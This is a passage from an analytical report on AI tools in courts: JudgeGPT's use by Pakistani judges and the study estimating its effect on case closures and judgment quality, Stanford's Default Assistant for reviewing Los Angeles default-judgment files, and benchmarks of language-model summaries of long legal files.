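General legal questions were by far the most common use, although the course warned against them because the answers are hard to verify and prone to hallucination. Targeted training reduced their share and increased the share of text improvement and summarising. In an article reposted by Telkom University, an anonymous trial judge whose caseload has not dropped below 1,000 in more than a decade said that JudgeGPT now gives the "crux" of a ten-page precedent in seconds. Such a summary can leave out a condition on which the ruling depended.

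The researchers also sorted conversations by how much the judge left to the program. In just over half, the judge sought only information. In about 17 percent, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted JudgeGPT to carry it out, for example by correcting the grammar of a draft. The researchers classed another 18 percent as "substantive AI delegation," in which the judge supplied little beyond the facts and asked JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, produce the reasoning or write the opinion. In one such prompt, a judge asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail.

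A fifth is a large share for a tool that its makers present as an assistant. If that share held for all of the roughly 378,000 prompts sent up to May 2026, users delegated part of the judging in about 75,000. Some of these prompts may have been course exercises, and a judge who asks for an outcome can still reject the answer. The prompts alone cannot establish over-reliance because they do not record what the judge did next. Mehmood and colleagues also do not report that a person checked how the prompts were sorted.

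According to Telkom University's article, training lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation. In the paper itself, the researchers write only that training seems to have made judges more confident in reaching a decision and then asking the AI to implement it.

### From trained judges to closed cases

Districts with more trained judges closed more cases, which is the best-known result of the experiment. Pakistan's Law and Justice Commission publishes yearly totals for each district but not for each judge, so the researchers could not use court records to compare judges with and without the tool. Instead they calculated each district's exposure, which is the number of judges assigned to the tool and targeted training in March 2024 divided by the number of judges serving there in 2023. They then fitted this equation to the totals of 118 districts from 2021 to 2024:

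cases closed = β × exposure × (1 in 2024, otherwise 0) + district effect + year effect + controls + error

The district effect accounts for some districts always closing more cases than others, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect all districts. Suppose two districts each closed 28,000 cases in 2023. In 2024, a district with no trained judges closes 29,000, and a district where a fifth of the judges had the training closes 30,848. The estimated effect of an exposure of 0.20 is the difference of 1,848 cases, so β is 1,848 / 0.20 = 9,240.

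The real estimate of β is 9,239. Exposure in the median district was about 0.20, which gives 9,239 × 0.20 = 1,848 more cases closed a year, or 6.3 percent of the 29,201 an average district closes. At the 25th percentile of exposure (about 6.7 percent of judges), the gain is 616 cases a year.

This is less direct than comparing individual judges, because chance decided which volunteers got the tool but not how many judges in each district volunteered. A district where 40 percent of judges signed up would tend to have higher exposure than one where 5 percent did. Courts with many volunteers may also have had a senior judge pushing everyone to clear old cases that year. The regressions control for the number of judges and vacancies, but not for the number of volunteers.

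The trial at first allowed a more direct comparison. In the design that Mehmood and colleagues recorded in October 2024, 492 of the judges who signed up in February served as controls while 487 others used the tool. Their April 2024 plan would have kept the controls waiting until November, but they received access in September. The final paper counts both sets of judges in the targeted-training group. The baseline survey asked all judges how many cases they had decided in the previous month, but the paper gives no later answers to that question. Later self-reported numbers would have been rough, but they would have shown whether the judges with the tool were the ones who decided more cases. Because they received access early, the controls may also have raised the 2024 totals in districts that the estimate treats as lightly exposed.

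The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The paper's cost calculation divides 9,239 extra cases a year by the average of 20 judges in a district, which gives about 462 more cases a year for each trained judge, or 38.5 a month. That would be an increase of a third over the 115 cases a month that a judge decided before. But from March to August 2024, when the first 487 judges were the only ones in the experiment with access, users sent about 28 prompts per judge a month, including coursework. Each trained judge would therefore have closed more extra cases than they sent prompts. Help with research and drafting seems unlikely to account for the whole increase, even though one good template can speed up many orders and many of the cases that courts close are short.

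The estimated effect of JudgeGPT could also include growth that had other causes. Pakistan's district courts closed 3.3 million cases in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024, a rise of about half, after equally large swings in earlier years. The year effect subtracts the same number of cases from every district, whether it closes 3,000 or 300,000. The estimate could therefore be too high if large courts had both higher exposure and a bigger rise in absolute numbers. The paper addresses this by using the logarithm of the number of trained judges and controlling for court size. The effect remains positive but, with all controls, is significant only at the 10 percent level.

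The paper's summary table also lists the exposure variable with a maximum of 48 and an average of 1.68, although the variable is a share of judges and cannot exceed 1. The paper does not explain this. It may be a labelling mistake in one table, but the figure of 1,848 depends on that variable.

Mehmood and colleagues ran many other checks. When they reshuffled the assignment 1,000 times, the real result for closed cases lay far outside what chance produced. The gain stayed positive when they left out any one region. Before 2024, the gap between the more exposed districts and the rest had not been growing. The trained judges did not report longer hours. These checks make it unlikely that the result is a fluke or comes from one unusual region. They are less convincing on whether the districts with many volunteers would have sped up anyway, because there are only three earlier years of data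 and the totals fluctuated greatly during that time.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* put a return of $38.50 per dollar in its headline, a figure that rests on the same estimate. If trained judges decide a third more cases, eight of them can do the work of ten. The calculation counts the other two salaries, about $24,600 a year, as savings and sets them against $624 for running the software. It leaves out the cost of developing the tool, teaching the course and supporting users. No court has cut a post, and the study describes the result as a benchmark for capacity, not an observed saving. The figures do show that the software is cheap to run, at about $64,000 for 27 months.

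The Decoder considers the gains a minimum because GPT-4 came before reasoning models, which write better and hallucinate less. Newer models would very probably give better answers. It is less certain that courts would close more cases, because the judges with generic training had the same model and hardly used it. Ash says the team has since updated the model and the database, but the published results on closed cases cover only the first nine months.

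The study's revised description in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans before they see results, also omits case totals. It lists AI use, perceived usefulness and the quality of written rulings as outcomes. According to the paper, the court statistics became available only later. This explanation is reasonable, but the result is less secure than one for an outcome chosen in advance.

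### The quality of the judgments

To check whether closing more cases led to more wrong rulings, the researchers first looked at appeals. On average, parties appealed 19 of every 1,000 closed cases to another judge of the same court system. At median exposure, this number fell by less than 0.2, and after the strictest correction for testing several outcomes, the decline could easily be chance. It is mildly reassuring that appeals did not rise noticeably. But many litigants cannot afford to appeal a wrong ruling, and others have little reason to appeal a routine one. If the extra cases were mostly simple, the appeal rate should have fallen even if contested rulings got worse. The share of rulings that higher courts overturn would be more informative, but those appeals can take years.

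The researchers also collected about 4,000 judgments that participating judges wrote before and after their course. They used GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, to compare earlier and later judgments by the same judge for clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning, without indicating which came first. The model rated the later judgment higher in 59 percent of comparisons for judges with targeted training and in 42 percent for the no-tool group.

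To check this grader, two experienced Pakistani lawyers each read the same 90 pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with GPT-5-mini on the better judgment 70.6 percent of the time and with each other 73.0 percent of the time. Where both lawyers preferred the same judgment, the model agreed with them 75.9 percent of the time. Chance agreement would be 50 percent, so the model's choices clearly reflect much of what lawyers notice, and a third lawyer might not have agreed with the two much more often.

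The model could still be biased despite the similar agreement rates. Random disagreements with the lawyers would only add noise to the comparison, but if the model tends to choose text that reads like a language model's output, its disagreements would push the result in one direction. Disagreement in 29 of 100 pairs is more than enough to produce a gap of 17 points. Such a bias is a real possibility because judgments from both groups with JudgeGPT contained more text that detection software classified as AI-written. Mehmood and colleagues could have reported how often the lawyers themselves preferred the later judgments in each group, but they give only the agreement rates.

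The difference in quality is also statistically weak. It comes from 259 judges, about a sixth of those in the experiment, and a joint test of both groups with the tool could not rule out zero effect (p = 0.19). Judgment length, readability, and measures of gender and religious bias did not change measurably, though the margins of error for bias were wide. The paper's ethics appendix warns that access without targeted training may reduce quality, but the paper's estimate for that group is positive and very imprecise.

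Pakistan does not digitise trial court judgments systematically, so the judges submitted the texts themselves as coursework. The organisers had promised the top one percent invitations to Zurich. A judge who hopes for an invitation and has just taken a course on drafting with AI may well choose a judgment that shows the tool at its best. Judges in the group without the tool could also win an invitation, but they had no JudgeGPT drafts to show.

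No one audited whether individual rulings were right. Independent lawyers would have to read the evidence and the law in a random sample of cases and check that each cited precedent exists and supports the point. The two lawyers in the study compared only the texts of judgments, so they could have preferred a well-organised ruling that overlooked the controlling precedent. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University, accepts in Telkom University's article that judges dealt with more cases more quickly but finds it unclear whether the quality of justice improved. In the same article, the economist David Autor calls the productivity gain modest but credible.

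The researchers built JudgeGPT and chose the measures of success, and one of them taught the course. This adds to the need for an outside audit. The researchers declare no financial interest and published many details that count against their results, including the fall in active users. Even so, people who had no part in the tool should pick the rulings and judge them.

### The Supreme Court's remarks

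Pakistan's Supreme Court endorsed JudgeGPT before any of these results appeared. It did so in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, a seven-year rent dispute between two brothers. After deciding the case, Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah used the delay to introduce a discussion of AI in the courts. The policy institute IPRI (2025) dates the decision to March 2025.

The court described JudgeGPT as tailored to Pakistani law and wrote that about 1,500 district judges were using it. Rabia Mustafa, a fellow at the School for Law and Development, reports that the court cited initial feedback of faster research and better orders. The number of users is too high, since the platform had 1,326 registered accounts and 692 active users in March 2025. The court was probably counting everyone enrolled in the experiment, including the judges without the tool. The praise was also not independent, since Mehmood and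 colleagues thank Justice Shah for his guidance and support in developing JudgeGPT and introducing it to the courts.

The court was much more guarded about AI in general. Abbasi's *Pakistan's top court urges AI guidelines to improve judicial efficiency* reports that the court told judges to "trust-but-verify" and cited a study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 58 percent of its legal answers. That rate does not apply to a tool that searches Pakistani rulings before answering, and only a test of JudgeGPT could show how often it hallucinates. The High Court of Sindh's *Fortnightly Bench Update* (2025) summarises the court's position as allowing AI to assist with research, case management and drafting, while human judges keep final responsibility for the decision.

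The court recommended that two national judicial bodies write guidelines on what judges may use AI for. In November 2025 a civil judge in Sindh was still calling for specific rules. In the comment *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, Jamali (2025) interprets the ruling as not supporting the "arbitrary" use of AI to write judgments, which is hard to reconcile with judges often asking JudgeGPT for drafts. Jamali also points to section 367 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which requires the presiding officer to write or dictate the judgment and to sign it. It is not obvious that a JudgeGPT draft counts as written or dictated by that officer.

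## Finding and showing evidence in a case file: default judgments in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, unlike in Pakistan, researchers have checked individual rulings for errors. A Stanford team audited default judgments that the court had granted and built a tool, the Default Assistant, to catch the same kinds of defects. It searches a case file for the evidence that a debt collector needs to win by default, shows the reviewer where it is, and flags what it cannot find. Unlike Learned Hand, a separate tool being tested in the same court, it does not draft rulings. The published results come from a simulation in which law students reviewed closed cases with a GPT-4.1 version of the tool.

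### What the court had let through

The plaintiffs in these cases are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from banks and other lenders and then sue the debtors. Only 6 percent of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond, so court staff are usually the only people who check the claim. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* requires debt buyers to prove the main facts of the debt with business records, backed by a sworn declaration. If the debt buyer has not complied, the court "shall not enter" a default judgment.

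Worledge and colleagues grouped the points that staff check into seven requirements. "Charge-off" is the moment when the original lender writes the debt off as a loss.

| Requirement | What the file must show | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and limitation period | Date stated and proved, lawsuit filed within four years of it | Refuse if too late, otherwise amend |
| Chain of owners | Every company that bought the debt after charge-off | Refuse if unproved, otherwise amend |
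| Sworn declaration | Signed by someone who knows the business records | Refuse |
| Request matches complaint | No more money requested than the complaint asked for | Reduce the amount |
| Charge-off balance | Amount stated and proved | Amend |
| Debtor's address | Last address in the original lender's records, stated and proved | Amend |
| Agreement to the debt | A contract, or a statement showing that the debtor used the account | Amend |

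The audit covered 188 cases filed in 2023 and 2024 that ended in default judgment. Three law students independently reviewed each case using guidelines that a practising lawyer had worked out with the court's judges and research attorneys, and the audit used the majority view. It found that 4 percent of the judgments should not have been entered at all because of defects, 10 percent should have been for less money, and 32 percent should have been entered only after the papers were corrected.

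About half of the sample came from requests for default judgment, regardless of outcome. The court had refused none of these on any of the seven grounds, although six had defects serious enough for refusal. The audit cannot show whether staff overlooked the defects or saw them and let them pass. The statute's ban also applies when an address is missing, although a judge may think that this defect does not justify another round of papers.

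Four percent of 30,000 requests is 1,200 judgments a year, and the researchers estimate there may be over a thousand. That figure is rough because it is based on only seven or eight cases. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate of about 2 to 8 percent, or 600 to 2,400 judgments. The 30,000 requests also cover debt collection in general, while the sample contains only cases brought by debt buyers. In an earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 cases and found four judgments that should have been for less money. That share rose to 10 percent in the larger sample.

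The auditors did not always agree either. On the last payment date and limitation period, two of them gave the same answer 88 percent of the time. Most files pass, so they would have agreed about 70 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.88 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.60, which researchers usually call moderate. The majority vote removes some of this disagreement, but a few of the "errors" in the audit and in the later trial are probably cases where careful lawyers would disagree.

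### From scanned pages to a recommendation

Suppose a debt buyer sues over a credit card debt in March 2024, and the complaint gives the date of the last payment as 4 December 2022. To meet the first requirement in the table, the complaint must state the date, the sworn evidence must support it, and the lawsuit must have started within four years of that date. The time limit comes from FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*, which forbids anyone to sue for the debt after that period. The court therefore has reason to check the time limit even if no defendant appears to object.

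The Default Assistant first runs optical character recognition on the whole file. The researchers chose a Microsoft service that preserves headings and tables, so that a date in an account statement stays in the same row as its payment. The program then stores each page as a separate passage. Unlike JudgeGPT's equal-length passages, whole pages keep column headings with their figures, though a table that runs over two pages is still split.

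The program then searches by meaning, using an OpenAI model and a query that the researchers wrote for that part of the requirement. It fetches four or ten pages for the language model, depending on the requirement. The average file has 55 pages, so the program leaves out at least 45 of them for each question.

GPT-4.1 reads the fetched pages and picks out the quotes and tables it needs, without answering the question yet. In the example, it might return the sentence from the complaint and a row from a statement on page 31 that lists a payment of $75 on 4 December 2022.

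Ordinary matching software then looks for each quote in the case file, ignoring spacing and tolerating small differences in wording. When it finds the passage, it replaces GPT-4.1's version with the text in the file, which is likely to correct slight misquotations. It discards any quote it cannot find, which should exclude sentences the model has invented.

Finally, GPT-4.1 receives the matched quotes and answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them. The reviewer can click a citation to open the original page, usually with the passage highlighted. The reviewer then makes the decision. Later steps can use what earlier ones found, so the program can compare the payment date with the filing date. In this example, the plaintiff sued after 15 months, which was within the time limit. A requirement is satisfied only if every part of it is.

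Many systems write the answer and the citations together, or add citations afterwards. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) proposed selecting the source passages before writing the answer. In tests on summaries and long answers, this made the citations more concise without lowering the quality of the text. Short citations matter because a reviewer with four minutes will not read a 30-page exhibit to check one date. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), by three of the Default Assistant's builders, calls a sentence verifiable only if users can easily see that the quotes support it.

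### What a matched quote proves

A matched quote proves that the text is in the file, but not that the model has interpreted it correctly or that nothing else in the file contradicts it.

Suppose the bank returned the $75 payment three days later, and the last payment that went through was in November 2019. The four years then ended in November 2023, so a lawsuit filed in March 2024 was too late. The next page of the statement shows the reversal, but only as a "returned item", so the search ranks that page low and does not pass it to GPT-4.1. The tool recommends "Satisfied" and cites a genuine quote from page 31. The reviewer opens page 31, finds the payment highlighted and agrees, more convinced of the wrong answer than before checking the citation.

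The researchers report that the search rarely missed relevant pages, but they observed this on the 20 cases they used to develop it. They could also have avoided the problem in most files by sending the model the whole file, since an average debt file would fit into a single request even with the GPT-4 models behind JudgeGPT. A model can still overlook a line in a long document, but the request would at least include the reversal, and the matching step would work just as well.

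"Not Satisfied" has a different weakness, because no quote can prove that something is absent. If the tool reports that no exhibit supports the date, the reviewer has to search the file or trust the tool. The matching step may also cause a wrong "Not Satisfied", because it discards any quote it cannot locate, even a genuine one. Matching cannot catch OCR errors either, because a misread date still matches the converted text. A reviewer would have to look at the page image to notice the error.

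The requirement itself can also be wrong. According to FindLaw's text of the statute, a debt buyer's complaint must state "the date of default or the date of the last payment", but Worledge and colleagues describe the requirement as the date of last payment only. If the tool applies their version, it will flag a complaint that gives only the date of default, although the statute allows this. The mistake would not show up in the accuracy figures, because the auditors used the same breakdown of the requirements as the tool.

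Karin Schwartz, a California judge who favours such tools, warns in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026) that a mistake built into a court-wide tool will recur far more consistently than one judge's mistake. She wants courts to be able to see what a system reviewed, which rule it applied, and why it flagged an issue or failed to. The Default Assistant's citations meet part of this demand. A list of the pages the search fetched would meet more of it, since a reviewer who knew that GPT-4.1 had not read page 32 could check that page.

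### The trial with law students

Sixty-six law students took part in a four-hour session. It began with 80 minutes of training, which the researchers designed with a research attorney who specialises in default judgments at the court. The students then went to separate rooms in two randomly assigned groups. Both groups worked through the same checklist with the same kind of files, but only one group saw the tool's recommendations and quotes. Each student reviewed 12 cases that the researchers had not used to develop the tool, with up to ten minutes for each. If time ran out, the website marked the unfinished items as satisfied.

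The analysis covers 204 reviews in each group. With 33 students per group and 12 cases per student, each group would have produced 396 reviews, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Students with the tool judged about 94 percent of requirements correctly, against 88 percent without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points before rounding, or 6.0 percent in relative terms. They also spent 12.8 seconds less on each requirement, or 25.9 percent less time. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. Their confidence in their answers rose by 2 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

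The next table compares the accuracy of the unaided students, the tool without a human reviewer, and the students with the tool.

| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and limitation period | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Chain of owners | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
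| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |

The first three gains in accuracy are statistically significant. For those three requirements, the reviewer has to search the exhibits for a particular fact, and checking a highlighted line is much quicker than finding it. The tool saved less time on the chain of owners, where the reviewer has to work out whether a series of sales fits together, and almost none on the agreement to the debt, which is usually in one obvious place.

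An earlier experiment cited by Worledge and colleagues fits this explanation. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, but summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

### Fewer false alarms

An accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake. A reviewer can miss a defect, which may cost the debtor part of their wages, or reject a file that is in order, which delays the debt buyer and means the court has to review the file again. Precision and recall separate the two. Precision is the share of rejections that were right, and recall is the share of defective items that the reviewer rejected.

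In 32 of the 204 reviews, the file failed the requirement on the last payment date and limitation period. The unaided students had a recall of 0.91, so they caught 0.91 × 32 = 29 defects and missed three. Their precision was 0.41, meaning that 41 percent of their rejections were correct, so they made 29 / 0.41 = 71 rejections, of which 42 were false alarms. With the tool, recall was 0.97 and precision 0.57, which gives 31 defects caught, one missed and 23 false alarms. Mistakes fell from 45 to 24, and 19 of the 21 mistakes avoided were false alarms.

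At most 11 of the 32 claims were filed too late, because only 11 reviews involved a defect of any kind that should have prevented the judgment. In the others, the plaintiff had left out the date or failed to prove it.

The same calculation works for the other requirements. These counts are reconstructions from rounded figures, but they reproduce the published accuracy for every requirement.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught, unaided | Caught, with tool | False alarms, unaided | False alarms, with tool |
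|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and limitation period | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of owners | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

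Of the 76 mistakes the tool prevented, 68 were false alarms. This helps students who reject too much, but the audit suggests that the court rejects too little, since it had granted judgment in every one of these cases. If court staff rarely raise false alarms, a tool that mainly prevents them will not improve their work much.

The students caught 75 defects with the tool and 67 without it. Six of the eight extra catches came from the requirement that the request match the complaint. Accuracy on that requirement hardly changed, because the students also raised five more false alarms, but the extra catches are probably the most valuable result for debtors, because six more judgments would have been for the right amount. On all the other requirements, the students caught 58 of 71 defects with the tool and 56 without it. In the 11 reviews with a defect that should have prevented the judgment,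 they caught that defect nine times with the tool and eight times without it.

For the debtor's address, recall fell from 0.68 to 0.63, a difference of one defect (12 found instead of 13), which is weak evidence of over-reliance. The earlier version of the paper analysed 217 reviews per group and also reported lower recall on the charge-off balance, again by one defect. With so few defects, the trial cannot show whether the tool makes people miss more or fewer of them.

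### Students, the tool, and both together

The published accuracies imply that, across 1,428 decisions in each group (204 reviews of seven requirements), the students made 167 mistakes alone and 91 with the tool. The tool made 106 on the same cases without a human reviewer. Accepting every recommendation would therefore have produced about four fifths of the improvement. The students' own judgment removed another 15 mistakes, but that difference is not statistically significant.

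The net figure is small because the students introduced new mistakes while correcting the tool's. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the tool's 106 mistakes, which means at least 54. At most 52 therefore remained, but the students' final total was 91, so they must have overruled a correct recommendation at least 39 times. They evidently did not accept the tool's recommendations automatically, but they could not reliably tell the good ones from the bad.

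Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation on a point the person would have judged correctly alone. The researchers could not observe the same student both with and without the tool, so they compared different students on the same case. They counted cases in which the tool was wrong, the student with the tool agreed with it, and the unaided student got the answer right. There were only a few such cases for each requirement, but they occurred across the requirements. The students gained more by accepting correct recommendations than they lost through over-reliance. The citations may have helped to limit over-reliance, but the published comparison has no group that saw the recommendations without them, so their effect cannot be measured from it.

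The researchers also tested whether the tool treats defendants differently by name. In 155 case files, they replaced the defendant's name throughout with names commonly associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white women or men, and ran each file eight times. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any of the groups they compared. This is good evidence that names alone have little effect on the tool, which is unsurprising for tasks such as checking whether an exhibit contains a date. The test did not cover addresses or spending patterns, which can also indicate ethnicity, or the decisions of the people who use the tool.

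### From the simulation to the court

The tool could be more or less useful to court staff than to the students. Staff have often reviewed hundreds of these files and had feedback from judges, so they may find mistakes in the recommendations more easily. But they have about four minutes per case, while the students had up to ten, and they have no standard checklist like the one on the study's website. A hurried reviewer might catch many more defects if the tool points to them, or might accept whatever it recommends. Habits could also change over months of use, and the students had only one session.

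The model is also out of date. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4.1 and other "older models" from ChatGPT in February, although developers could still use GPT-4.1 then. A current model would very probably make fewer than 106 mistakes, but reviewers who rarely see the tool make a mistake may check it less carefully.

Cutting the time spent on each request by a quarter would save the court only about 500 hours a year. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time post. If staff instead spent as long on each file as the auditors did, about 14 minutes, they would need another 5,000 hours, or around three more people. Hiring three more attorneys could be a reasonable expense if it avoided hundreds of wrong judgments a year. Rising caseloads strengthen the argument for a tool, but the court could also start with the checklist. Even without the tool, students who had a checklist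 and enough time caught three quarters of the defects in files that the court had approved.

Software also makes rules harder to change. Several judges at the court are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which limit the use of second-hand statements as evidence. Human reviewers would need a memo and some training to apply the change, but someone would also have to rewrite and retest the Default Assistant's queries. The researchers built each requirement as a separate module to make this easier, but they describe the problem as unsolved.

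The next step is a year-long study with the court, which, according to the earlier version of the paper, would bring the tool into live work before any permanent use. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), published in August, reports new funding for up to three years of tests in real court settings and lists the Default Assistant among the tools the team is "piloting and evaluating". Stanford Impact Labs' *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice*, the funder's project page, also describes a pilot. Neither gives results or makes clear whether staff have used the tool on live cases. Both present the work mainly as help for tenants, but the published trial included only debt cases. Eviction cases require a reviewer to read leases and rent ledgers, and the researchers hypothesize that the tool would be useful there.

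Stanford's Rhode Center, which helped develop the tool, promises on its project page that new technology can find more invalid requests while "dramatically reducing" the time and resources spent. In the trial, the tool cut the time by about a quarter but, outside one requirement, barely increased the number of defects caught. The court study could test the promise properly if some staff used the checklist alone and others used the checklist and the tool, all working at the speed the court requires. Independent lawyers would then have to read a sample of the files each group approved, including the pages the tool never fetched.

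## Summaries, timelines and draft rulings

The Default Assistant directs a reviewer to particular pages of the file, while a summary lets the reader skip most of the file. The lawyer or program that writes the summary has to choose which facts to keep and how to order and word them.

### An accurate summary of an oven dispute

Suppose a bakery sues the supplier of an oven that will not stay hot. The supplier asks for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial if the evidence leaves no important fact in dispute. The supplier argues that the bakery reported the defect too late. Six documents in this invented file matter:

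| Document | Content | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Buyer must report defects in writing within 30 days of delivery | Yes |
| Delivery note | Oven delivered on 3 March | Yes |
| Owner's sworn statement | She phoned the supplier on 10 March | Yes |
| Supplier's email of 12 March | "No need to write in, we've logged the fault" | No |
| Bakery's letter | Reports the defect on 20 April | Yes |
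| Manager's sworn statement | No written report arrived before the letter | Yes |

A program might summarise the file like this:

> The contract required the bakery to report defects in writing within 30 days of delivery. The supplier delivered the oven on 3 March. The bakery's letter is dated 20 April, 48 days later. The owner claims that she telephoned the supplier on 10 March. The supplier's manager states that no written report arrived before the letter.

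Every sentence in the summary is true, and each could link to the right page. A judge who relied on it would probably rule for the supplier. But a supplier that tells a customer not to write in may have given up its right to a written report, so the email, which the judge has no reason to look for, could be enough to send the case to trial.

The summary's order and wording also favour the supplier. Because it opens with the 30-day rule, the phone call reads like an excuse. If it opened with a customer who phoned a week after delivery, the rule would look more like a technicality. In it, the owner "claims" and the manager "states", although both gave their accounts under oath.

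A timeline gives the program less choice than a summary does about what to include. If the program has to list every dated document, the email of 12 March appears between the phone call and the letter, and a clerk can count the entries against the file. But a timeline can distort the case by presenting a claim as a fact. The entry "10 March: owner phones supplier" records a call that only the owner says took place. Each entry would have to name its source, and somebody still has to notice that the email matters because of a clause in the contract.

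### What models leave out of long files

To measure what a summary omits, researchers need a good one to compare it with. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026), a benchmark in which no court took part, used summaries from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website where legal experts spend one to four hours on each summary. It gave 12 language models the documents from 100 civil rights cases, in five groups from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, or very roughly 60 to 1,000 pages. The instructions listed 26 kinds of information to include where they applied, such as the filing date, the parties, the rulings and any settlement. Another language model then compared the facts in each summary with those in the expert's.

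Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 66.6 percent of the facts in its summary matching the expert's (precision) and 55.3 percent of the expert's facts included (recall). If the expert recorded 40 facts, Gemini's summary would have included about 22 of them, plus about 11 that the expert did not have.

Some of those 11 may be true, because a true fact that the expert chose to leave out also counts against the model. Dou and colleagues conclude that the models were more prone to omit key information than to hallucinate. This way of counting exaggerates hallucination, which makes their conclusion safer.

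The omissions were very uneven. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.97 for the filing date but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for the three items about settlements. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so the settlement scores are rough. The scores probably differ because the parties' names recur throughout a file, while a settlement appears rarely and usually near the end. The supplier's email in the oven case is similar, since it appears only once, in an exhibit.

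Most models also did worse on longer files. The scores below are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, which combine precision (P) and recall (R) as 2 × P × R / (P + R).

| Model | Most it could take in (tokens) | Score at 32,000 tokens | Score at 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 57.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | 52.6 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200,000 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 128,000 | 53.8 | 34.1 |

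When a file was too long for a model, the researchers cut off the end of each document, so Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma did not receive some pages. GPT-4.1 received everything and still lost more than ten points, so a larger capacity alone does not solve the problem. GPT-5 did not have such a large drop, but it started from a lower score.

These scores probably understate the models' performance. For the longest files, the experts wrote summaries of about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800, and a shorter summary has to leave out more. The grading was also imperfect. The best open grading model scored only 69 on this scale when Dou and colleagues compared it with people who extracted facts from the same summaries, so even a perfect summary might not have come near 100.

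All 12 models are also well behind the current best, which would very probably score higher. But any summary of 1,000 pages leaves out nearly everything, and the score gives a decisive email no more weight than a routine filing. A higher score would therefore not show a court whether the summary had kept the right facts.

The researchers also had models go through each file in pieces of 16,000 tokens and update a checklist after each piece. Recall was on average 28 points higher than in the summaries by the five best models, and nearly 37 points higher for settlements. Part of the gain came from not having to condense, since a checklist can be as long as it needs to be. But a wrong entry tended to stay on the list. It may make sense for a court to have a program build such a list first and write the summary from it, so that a research attorney can see what the summary left out.

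### Checking a summary against testimony

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that does something similar for depositions, the transcripts of sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial. A language model extracts from the transcript every fact that makes sense on its own, with page and line numbers. A second model looks for each fact in the summary and marks it as fully present, partly present or missing. The reader gets a list of the missing facts and decides which to add.

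The prototype also checks whether each citation is accurate and sufficient. In one example, a summary gave the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million and cited a passage that contained the amount but did not mention life insurance. The prototype marked the citation as insufficient, a problem that a reader who only glanced at the passage would have missed.

Such a list would probably have exposed the missing email in the oven case, if the same method worked on exhibits. But a language model also writes the list of facts, so a fact it overlooks is missing from both the summary and the check. A long transcript may also yield hundreds of missing facts, most of which don't belong in a summary. Farzi and colleagues suggest that users could label the vital ones, but users would already need to know the case fairly well to do so.

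The prototype ran on nine public transcripts of about 3,760 lines each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries and Claude 3 Haiku checked them; both models are long out of date. The researchers report no test with lawyers, so nobody knows whether the list helps people find omissions or how long they take to work through it. One of the three researchers works for Nextpoint, which also supported the research with a gift.

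### Highlighting against summaries

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), the experiment whose results were consistent with the Default Assistant's, is also the most direct comparison of highlighting with summarizing. The researchers recruited 206 students from nine American law schools in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Each student read three legal complaints and answered questions about them, and was randomly assigned to receive highlighting, a one-sentence summary, both or neither.

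The summary and the shading both came from the same neural network, a commercial tool from Thomson Reuters. The website shaded each word of the complaint according to how much it had influenced the summary. Nobody had designed the shading to help readers answer questions.

Highlighting cut the average time from 1,338 to 941 seconds, while summaries alone saved no measurable time. Students with both were faster than those without help. They seemed to be slower than those with highlighting alone, but the evidence for that difference is weak. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 percent in every group.

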